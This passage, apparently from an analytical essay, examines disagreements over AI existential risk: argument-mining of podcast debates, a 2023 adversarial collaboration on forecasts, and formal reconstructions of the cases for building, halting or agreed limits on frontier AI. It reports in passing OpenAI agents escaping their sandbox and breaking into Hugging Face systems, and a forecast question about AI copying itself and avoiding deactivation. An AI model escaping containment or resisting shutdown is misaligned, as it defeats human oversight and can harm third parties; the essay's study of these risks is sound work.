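| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (what a term covers) | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.1% |

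To find the disagreements, the models compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 82% of the pairs as conflicting, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions, and then looked for the premises that clashed. A disagreement is derived if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and a root otherwise.

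Causal claims and forecasts make up only 39% of the premises but two-thirds of the root disagreements. Factual claims are the most common type of premise, but opponents dispute them about half as often as you would expect from their share of the premises. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen and how the world works, and less about present facts or what would be desirable.

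This result depends on separating forecasts from facts. In an earlier version of the paper, Koçak and colleagues used only four types of disagreement: definitional, factual, causal and moral. Counting forecasts as factual again would make factual disagreements the largest group of root disagreements, at about 45%. The separation is still sensible, because researchers can check claims about today's systems now but can't yet check forecasts about superintelligence.

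Other debates about AI have a different pattern. On employment, 48% of the root disagreements are about forecasts, since the main question is whether new jobs will replace lost ones as they did in the past. On AI and human relationships, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs conflict. For example, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but values contact with people more, so further data on loneliness wouldn't settle their difference.

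### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, including three roots:

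- Forecast: LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which leaves time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, to modify themselves eventually and to interact with malicious people.
- Causal: LeCun thinks that people can use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that existential risks allow no second chance.
- Factual: LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy's answer is again that there is no second chance.

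The other four disagreements follow from the forecast. One is whether engineers can make AI safe through adjustments, as they did with jet engines over decades, or whether safe AI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

Koçak and colleagues say that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and that their dispute reduces to three questions that researchers could study. It is safe to assume that the men share this value, but comparing the extracted arguments didn't establish this, because neither argument contains a premise about values.

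The three roots are also less clear than they look. Two claims are supposed to conflict only if they can't both be true, but superintelligence could emerge gradually and still modify itself. LeCun could also accept that there is no second chance after extinction, but reply that good AI systems would stop a rogue one long before then. The real disagreement seems to be whether a system's danger would become apparent while somebody could still stop it. Neither extracted argument includes a premise about this, although Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers get only one try is close. Even the two conclusions may be compatible, since airlines manage the risk of crashes even though nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash.

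The exact percentages call for some caution, since this is the paper's main example and the models often differed. For existential risk, the first two models both found the conflict that ended up in the final list 74% of the time, and they traced it to the same premises 60% of the time. Even when the models agreed, they could have shared a misreading.

People checked only the extraction of arguments from the summaries. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. They had no reservations about 196 of the models' arguments and found nothing invented. They did not check the summaries against the podcast in this exercise, nor did they check the judgments about which claims conflict.

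The podcast is also a narrow sample. One host chose the guests and the questions, and the conversations lean toward science and technology. The comparison can pair a guest from 2018 with one from 2026, although AI had changed enormously and neither had a chance to reply to the other. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. Koçak and colleagues estimate that forecasts' share of root disagreements is 11 to 19 percentage points higher than their share of premises, after allowing for each conclusion appearing in many pairs.

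### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts gave a much higher chance of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments, or hadn't met anyone who could make a good case for concern. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

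The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. They read background material, argued on an online forum and had a call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. This small change was partly a response to the news. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

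The two sides seem to have understood each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. Their arguments also had a similar form, since skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually end with one side adopting the other's view either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Tetlock also worked on the AI study. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results favored the opponent's view over their own. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little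 wider." These figures may make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

### How much is a crux worth?

Rosenberg et al. and their participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

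The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Suppose someone's probability of catastrophe is p now and would be q after a particular answer. The size of that update is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average size of the update, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. It is highest when the answer reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

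For example, suppose someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks a crux event is 20% likely. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The question of whether the event will happen is worth only about 5% of the maximum. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3%, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%.

The value of discrimination measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would report by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Two participants, with the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how the measure works.

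| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a report | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if there is such a report | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there is not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities of a report into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, down from 22.7 now. On the logarithmic scale they use, resolving the question would be expected to reduce the disagreement by 5.35%. (They give the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently by reducing the original 22.7 by that percentage.) If METR does report these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more. The expected narrowing comes from the other case, in which years pass without such a report and Yael becomes less worried.

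The gap would not shrink on average if Blake and Yael gave the report the same probability. Yael's estimate could rise to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%, but weighted by Yael's own probabilities, these changes cancel out. The same holds for anyone with coherent probabilities, because a person who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. Blake thinks the report is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall by nearly two points. This is one reason why identifying the source of a disagreement need not reduce it. Finding a crux doesn't tell either person the answer, and until they learn it, each has reason to think the other will have to change their estimate.

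People may also disagree about what an event would imply about the risk from AI. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth could mean that dangerously capable AI had arrived, or that people had learned to control it.

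The two groups also trusted different people. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. On average, learning the answer to this question would widen the gap between the groups.

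### Timing and long arguments

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

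Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly that would give AI power over events. The median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The agreement over a thousand years may be partly superficial, because a skeptic who fears widespread misery and a concerned participant who fears extinction can give the same total probability of a bad outcome.

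Concerned participants and skeptics also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments, such as those about power-seeking. Skeptics doubted that such reasoning helps anyone forecast the future, and wanted to see real systems do dangerous things first. Skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

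The podcast study was poorly suited to detecting disagreements about what justifies a belief. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't separate these from disagreements about the world. The table's examples about extraordinary claims and untestable claims, both from the investor Marc Andreessen, concern standards of evidence, but the models classified one as a disagreement about values and the other as a disagreement about definitions.

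They also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that the AI debate is not mainly a moral conflict. Both studies point to differences in forecasts and causal beliefs. But the collaboration mostly asked for probabilities, and values affect what people want to do about a risk more than how large they think it is. A study of what each side wanted governments to do might have found more moral disagreement.

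### Objections and early scores

Rosenberg and colleagues had few participants and chose them in a way that made agreement less likely. All the skeptics had already heard some of the arguments in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks, so nobody can tell how much of the small change came from the discussions.

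Catastrophe was defined very narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left most people alive didn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they came to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as defined. But much of the gap between the groups remains under a looser definition. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

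Participants considered the crux questions one at a time, usually for only ten minutes each. Several surprising answers together might bring the groups much closer than any single one would.

Most of these questions will not have answers until 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. They had also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected this in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

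These results are a reason to trust the skeptics' timelines less, but they don't show that the skeptics were wrong about the danger. The two groups' disagreement about the danger didn't depend on faster progress in mathematics. One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

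### Agreeing on what to do

One skeptic in the collaboration thought the same policies were justified whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity. So people who disagree about the size of a risk can support the same measures, and several groups have looked for such measures since 2025.

Some of these efforts unite people who disagree about other things. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition that wants mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Its members disagree about politics, but not necessarily about AI risk. Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) describes a statement called "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. It is only four sentences long, so signers had few premises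 to accept. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two aims for the polarized camps to share: a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build it.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is the clearest joint statement on AI itself by people who disagree about it. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity. They had earlier explained there why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. But in the joint statement, the two sides list eleven points of agreement. They want independent audits of the most advanced systems,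 government experts who can track the technology, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own.

Before writing the statement, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Similarly, few of the adversarial collaboration's questions about the years to 2030 usefully separated the groups.

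Both camps also agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do, and that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed such AI within a decade. *AI 2027* says this will probably happen, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. This disagreement fits Sabien's description of a double crux. It may take years to check who is right, but Eli and colleagues are working on measures that could show sooner which future is coming.

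Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage AI partly through controls that work even when alignment fails. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two sides' agreement on policy may not last if such AI arrives.

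## What does a formalized dispute over AI strategy look like?

People can agree on audits and whistleblower protection and still disagree about whether anyone should build the most capable AI at all. Amodei argues that a company that takes safety seriously should keep building it, Yudkowsky and Soares want development to halt, and Altman and Brockman have proposed limits that all labs would agree to. None of them has published their case as numbered premises. The reconstructions, contradiction test and argumentation framework below are original work based on their recent texts, and none of the five has endorsed them.

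### The case for building

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". His reason for taking part is the founding idea of Anthropic, that a careful company near the front can pull its rivals toward better practices. By this Amodei does not mean rushing to finish safe AI before others finish unsafe AI. In short:

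- Others will build powerful AI anyway.
- If anyone builds powerful AI, the outcome will be better with a careful company in front.
- Therefore, a careful company should build it.

This is invalid. Suppose the risk of disaster depends on how fast the race is and on who leads it:

| | Slower race | Faster race |
|---|---|---|
| Careless company in front | 20% | 35% |
| Careful company in front | 15% | 25% |

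Both premises are true, because others build powerful AI in all four cases and a careful leader lowers the risk at either speed. But suppose the race stays slow only if the careful company doesn't join. Joining then raises the risk from 20% to 25%, because the extra speed adds 15 percentage points and the company's care removes only 10.

The argument needs at least four more premises:

- By taking part, the company does less harm by speeding up the race than it does good by being careful.
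- The company will spend its lead on safety.
- Building is also better than any third option.
- The company should do whatever leads to the best outcome.

With these premises added, the conclusion follows even without the two original ones. If building is better than staying out and every other option, and the company should choose the best option, then it should build. The original premises, and the one about spending the lead, are reasons to believe that the company does more good than harm, and the two sides should be arguing about whether it does.

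Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but doesn't say by how much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". On the other side, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company held back its first Claude model, which probably cost it billions of dollars, and a race began anyway. That is some evidence that one company's restraint changes little. But Anthropic was then the smallest frontier company, and the same decision today could have a much larger effect.

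Anthropic seems to think it knows things that would speed up its rivals. When outside evaluators wrote METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such details secret removes one way the company could speed up the race, but rivals could still work faster because they see how good Anthropic's models are.

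The evidence is better on whether the company will use its lead for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the six-week delay is nearly half of such a lead. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports a further commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

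Critics doubt that such commitments will last. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly walking back safety commitments, and of lobbying against strong regulation. Outsiders could check some of this if they knew how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

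The most obvious third option is to set a good example from second place. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei himself writes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Amodei therefore also needs to argue that the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed.

As evidence of that influence, he says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits name a practice only to show that they fit in. *Two Anthropics* adds that rivals might have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators.

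### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Kraus lists their reasons: companies are openly trying to build it and have strong profit motives, AI could automate AI research, and nothing in physics rules it out. So they agree with Amodei that others will build it unless something stops them. He treats this as a reason to take part, and they treat it as a reason for a treaty:

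- If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die.
- Unless governments halt development, someone will build it with today's methods.
- Therefore, governments should halt development.

This is also invalid. Suppose governments sign a treaty and most developers obey, but one state trains a superintelligence in secret, and everyone dies. Both premises are true, and the halt achieved nothing except to give the lead to the developer that ignored it. Three more premises deal with cases like this:

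- Governments can verify a halt.
- The halt will last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely.
- The halt will cost less than the risk it removes is worth.

The argument also needs the value premise that governments should act whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

Verification and duration determine how much risk a halt removes. Let h be the chance that it works, p the risk without it and r the risk if it works. If a failed halt changes nothing, the expected reduction in risk is:

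h × (p − r)

The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration ended with a risk estimate of 20%. If a halt has a 40% chance of working and would cut that risk to 5%, it lowers the risk by 6 percentage points on average. The median skeptic ended with an estimate of 0.12%, so the same halt could lower the risk by at most about 0.05 points. The benefit shrinks if a failed halt raises the risk because only careful developers obeyed it. If a failed halt adds 10 points of risk, the 60% chance of failure cancels out the 6-point reduction for the concerned participant.

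Amodei's objections to a halt fit these premises well. On verification, he wrote in January that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any real means of enforcement. On the harm from delay, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ten-year halt would have to prevent enough risk to justify delaying such cures, and many people who never agreed to the delay would suffer from it.

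The two sides also disagree about how much extra time would be enough. Amodei thinks that even a year or two, if developers used it to study alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been much less useful, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's present knowledge and skill are nowhere near enough to solve the alignment problem, which suggests a far longer halt. One reason they give, according to Kraus, is that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. If so, people would also have trouble telling when it was safe to end the halt.

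### The case for agreed limits

OpenAI gives a single reason both for building AI and for limiting it, which is that people should be more capable and remain in control of the future. The argument for agreed limits is roughly:

- People should remain in control of the future.
- AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned.
- Smarter AI that people can still control has great benefits.
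- A lab that limits itself while others don't will fall behind.
- Therefore, labs should agree on limits and pass each one only when they have shown adequate safeguards.

Faisal (2026) quotes the premise about perfectly aligned AI in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This premise distinguishes the argument from the other two, which treat alignment as the main problem. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to keep some limit in place even after researchers solve alignment. As evidence that a lone cautious lab falls behind, Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that, after an agent escaped its sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

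The argument has no premise that the limits can be measured. Altman and Brockman favor measuring them by perplexity, which depends only on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. So every lab could stay within the agreed perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable, perhaps too capable to control. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports the aim and offered to work on shared measures. He considers this kind of score an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

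The argument also assumes that enough labs will join. Amodei has made a similar proposal, and the Toda Peace Institute objects that rules for democracies alone are not enough if the risks are as great as he says. It wants the United Nations to start developing verification methods that can work between rivals who don't trust each other.

A single company cannot choose limits as a third option, because they exist only if others agree. It can still campaign for them while it builds, as Amodei does. He wants legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so his position is closer to OpenAI's than the word "build" suggests.

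### Testing for a contradiction

Much of the dispute depends on whether an agreement to stop or slow AI development is possible. Two familiar-sounding claims are that no agreement can ever stop development and that companies will agree to slow down when danger is near. These are test sentences, not quotations, and none of the people above has asserted both in one text.

Slowing is not stopping, so read literally the claims can both be true. To test the stronger conflict, let A(t) mean that an agreement is holding back development at time t, and let D(t) mean that danger is near at time t:

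- For every t, not A(t).
- For every t, if D(t), then A(t).

A model finder would still report that these claims are consistent, giving as an example a world in which danger is never near. They become inconsistent once we add the premise that danger will be near at some time, which everyone in this dispute takes seriously. The second claim requires an agreement at that time, and the first rules one out.

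The natural repair is to say that agreement is impossible only until there has been a clear warning. With W(t) for "there has been a clear warning by time t", the first claim becomes:

- For every t, if not W(t), then not A(t).

All three claims can now be true together. But they imply that danger will never come near without a warning first, because if danger is near, there is an agreement, and if there is an agreement, there has been a warning. Somebody who makes this repair has to believe two things that evidence can bear on: that AI systems will fail visibly while they are still too weak to do the worst damage, and that people will then act in time.

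In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it was a visible failure well short of catastrophe. Amodei warned that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, people may have less than a year between a warning and serious danger.

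The response was quick, but none of it obliges anyone to slow down. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. By the end of September, six AI companies had signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The United States also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

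It is also hard to say how much of the response was due to the warning. The Decoder reported in June that Altman and Pachocki were already calling for an international body that could slow development if needed. In September OpenAI asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, citing early evidence that AI was speeding up research. Amodei likewise gave faster progress as one of his two reasons for changing his mind; the other was the Hugging Face incident. The weak response would not surprise Yudkowsky and Soares, who think humanity is bad at responding to shocks. Kraus considers that claim too sweeping to accept without much more evidence, and one accord is not enough to settle the question.

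In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", and in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". A critic might call this the original contradiction, but he presents the second view as a change of mind and gives reasons for it. His November essay still rejects stopping but calls for slower progress, and those two positions are compatible. OpenAI's principles contain only one of the two claims, an expectation that labs and governments will sometimes need to solve safety problems together before work proceeds.

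### Which arguments stand?

An argumentation framework can show how the objections to building and halting interact. It needs five arguments to start with:

- Build: a careful company should keep building.
- Halt: governments should stop development.
- Race: taking part speeds up the race. This attacks Build.
- Unverifiable: nobody can verify a halt. This attacks Halt.
- Chips: monitoring AI chips makes a halt verifiable. This attacks Unverifiable.

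Build and Halt also attack each other. Build depends on the premise that others will keep building whatever anyone does, and a successful halt would make that premise false.

Nothing attacks Race or Chips, so both are accepted. Race defeats Build and Chips defeats Unverifiable, which leaves Halt with no undefeated attackers. The only extension under the grounded, preferred or stable rule is therefore {Race, Chips, Halt}.

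A further argument, Small, is that one company's effect on the race is small. It attacks Race, so Race no longer counts against Build. Build and Halt are left attacking each other, so there are two preferred extensions, {Small, Chips, Build} and {Small, Chips, Halt}. The grounded extension contains only Small and Chips, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither policy.

Chips can also be attacked, for instance by the argument that nobody has shown that monitoring works between hostile states. The verdict then depends on which of the two replies is in the framework:

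| | Nothing attacks Chips | "Monitoring is unproven" attacks Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing attacks Race | Halt | Neither |
| Small attacks Race | Tie | Build |

Two replies are enough to produce every possible verdict. "Neither" means the careful company stays out and everyone else carries on, which none of the three proposals recommends.

These verdicts depend on which attacks are included, and Small attacks Race but not Build. If a company has little effect on how fast its rivals work, it may also have little effect on how carefully they work, and the case for building relies on the second effect. Amodei says that being in front increases both effects. Small should therefore probably attack Build too, and Halt would then win again, as long as nothing attacks Chips. A defender of building can avoid this by adding a premise, which may be true, that rivals readily copy safety practices but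 can't work faster than their supply of chips allows.

Leaving out agreed limits also favors Halt. Suppose someone adds a sixth argument, Limits, that labs should build only up to limits they have agreed on. It conflicts with Halt, and also with Build if Build means building without such limits. In the original framework, before anyone adds Small, Race still defeats Build, but Halt and Limits attack each other and tie. If perplexity is the only measure, Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning attacks Limits, and Halt wins again. A better measure would answer his objection and restore the tie.

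Finally, the framework treats Build and Halt as rivals, although one is advice to a company and the other is advice to governments. Someone could believe that a careful company should build until governments stop everyone, and that governments should stop everyone soon. Amodei rejects this combination because he considers a halt undesirable as well as infeasible. Others at AI companies could accept it, and they should then remove the attacks between Build and Halt.

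### What would test the premises?

The table sorts the main premises using three of the types from the podcast study.

| Kind | Premise | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Taking part adds less risk than the company's care removes | Whether rivals slow down when the company delays a model | A race began although Anthropic held back Claude (TIME) |
| Causal | Rivals copy a careful leader | Whether they adopt practices that no regulator is asking for | Rivals have similar frameworks, but regulation may explain them (*Two Anthropics*) |
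| Causal | Chip monitoring would expose a secret training run | A trial in which one team hides a run and inspectors look for it | Verification between rivals still needs work (Toda Peace Institute) |
| Forecast | Others will build powerful AI nearly as fast | The gap between the leading models and the next best | A few months between American companies, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months to Chinese models (StanislavKrym) |
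| Forecast | The company will spend its lead on safety | Independent checks of how it uses its computing power | A six-week delay, but also accusations of broken commitments (*What could be more topical on the EAF*) |
| Forecast | A warning will lead to agreement in time | What governments and labs agree to after each incident | A voluntary accord (Mascellino) |
| Forecast | A halt would last long enough | How quickly alignment research advances, and whether states keep to a short trial halt | No halt to observe; estimates of the time needed differ widely |
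| Value | The risk avoided matters more than the benefits lost | Asking each side what it would choose if it accepted the other's forecasts | Amodei stresses cures as well as risks; Yudkowsky and Soares stress extinction |
| Value | The company should do whatever leads to the best outcome | Asking opponents whether they would accept building if it lowered the risk | None of the texts above addresses this directly |

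Anthropic's delay is a small natural experiment on the first premise. If rivals use the six weeks to catch up, one company's caution probably does little to slow the race. If they also delay, one company's influence may be larger than Small implies. But a single delay can't show much, because OpenAI had already paused some of its own work for other reasons, and rivals may have set their schedules months earlier.

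If the leading AI company is only a few months ahead, others could soon match it. But they might have been slower without it, since they may have learned from its products or worked harder because of them. To support the claim that others will build powerful AI anyway, Amodei needs to estimate how fast they would move if Anthropic dropped out.

Better forecasts would not resolve every disagreement. Suppose both sides agreed that a ten-year halt would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and delay cures that would have saved millions of lives. They could still disagree about whether to halt, for example because they gave different weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Someone could also accept every causal claim and forecast in the case for building AI and still refuse to work on it, because they think it is wrong to help build a technology that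 might kill everyone, even to make it safer.

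## Does the formal version say what the author meant?

The formal version of Amodei's case for building powerful AI adds four premises to the two he gives in order to make the argument valid. A single premise would have been enough: "If others will build powerful AI anyway, and the outcome will be better with a careful company in front, then a careful company should build it." But that version would not show a critic where to look for a mistake.

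### Validity is cheap

Skeptics of formalizing point out that any argument with premises P and conclusion C becomes valid if you add the premise "if P, then C". *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites prose arguments as lists of premises. When an argument isn't deductive, the software adds "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." One of the paper's examples of a fallacy is "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious", and the added premise would make even that valid.

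"If P, then C" is the weakest premise that makes the argument from P to C valid, because any other premise that does so implies it. Someone who accepts P and rejects C has already rejected this if-then claim, so adding it only records that they disagree.

An added premise is more informative if people can find evidence for or against it without first deciding whether the conclusion is true. They can do this for one premise added to Amodei's case, that the company does more good by being careful than harm by speeding up the race. Blumson showed that a premise in Anselm's argument is equivalent to God's existence, so people can't assess that premise without first deciding whether God exists.

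The claim "If AI systems become very capable, they will endanger us" doesn't say why capability would lead to danger. A more informative claim is that whenever one group is far more capable than another, the weaker group is in danger. People can test that claim on other cases, such as AI Impacts' example of corporations.

Gregor Betz, who co-wrote the climate engineering study, now trains language models to reconstruct arguments. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) gives an example about Super PACs, American groups that raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The argument is that these groups are reshaping elections and giving their contributors more power to choose candidates, so organized moneyed interests are gaining power. The reconstruction adds roughly the premise that if any type of organization does both things, organized moneyed interests are gaining power. A critic can look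 for a counterexample because the premise covers any type of organization. A group funded by millions of small donors would give its contributors more power without helping moneyed interests. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the contributors are rich and organized, which a bare "if P, then C" would have hidden.

### One sentence, two arguments

Suppose someone says: "Advanced AI systems seek power, and systems that seek power are dangerous, so the next advanced AI system will be dangerous." English allows "advanced AI systems" to mean all of them or only some. With A for "is an advanced AI system", S for "seeks power", D for "is dangerous" and n for the next advanced system, the two readings are:

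| | "All" | "Some" |
|---|---|---|
| About advanced AI | ∀x (A(x) → S(x)) | ∃x (A(x) ∧ S(x)) |
| About seeking power | ∀x (S(x) → D(x)) | ∀x (S(x) → D(x)) |
| About the next system | A(n) | A(n) |
| Conclusion | D(n) | D(n) |
| Valid? | Yes | No |

A model finder would refute the "some" reading with a counterexample in which one advanced system seeks power and is dangerous, and the next does not seek power and is harmless.

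Under the principle of charity, readers choose the strongest argument that the author's words allow, because refuting a weak version proves little if a better one is available. But the principle doesn't clearly settle whether the premise that advanced systems seek power is about all of them or only some. The argument is valid if the premise covers all advanced systems, but then a single one that doesn't seek power makes the premise false. Reading it as "some" makes the premise much easier to believe, but then nothing follows about the next system. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had the same problem with Lowe's argument, which they could make valid only by using premises he rejects or changing what he wrote.

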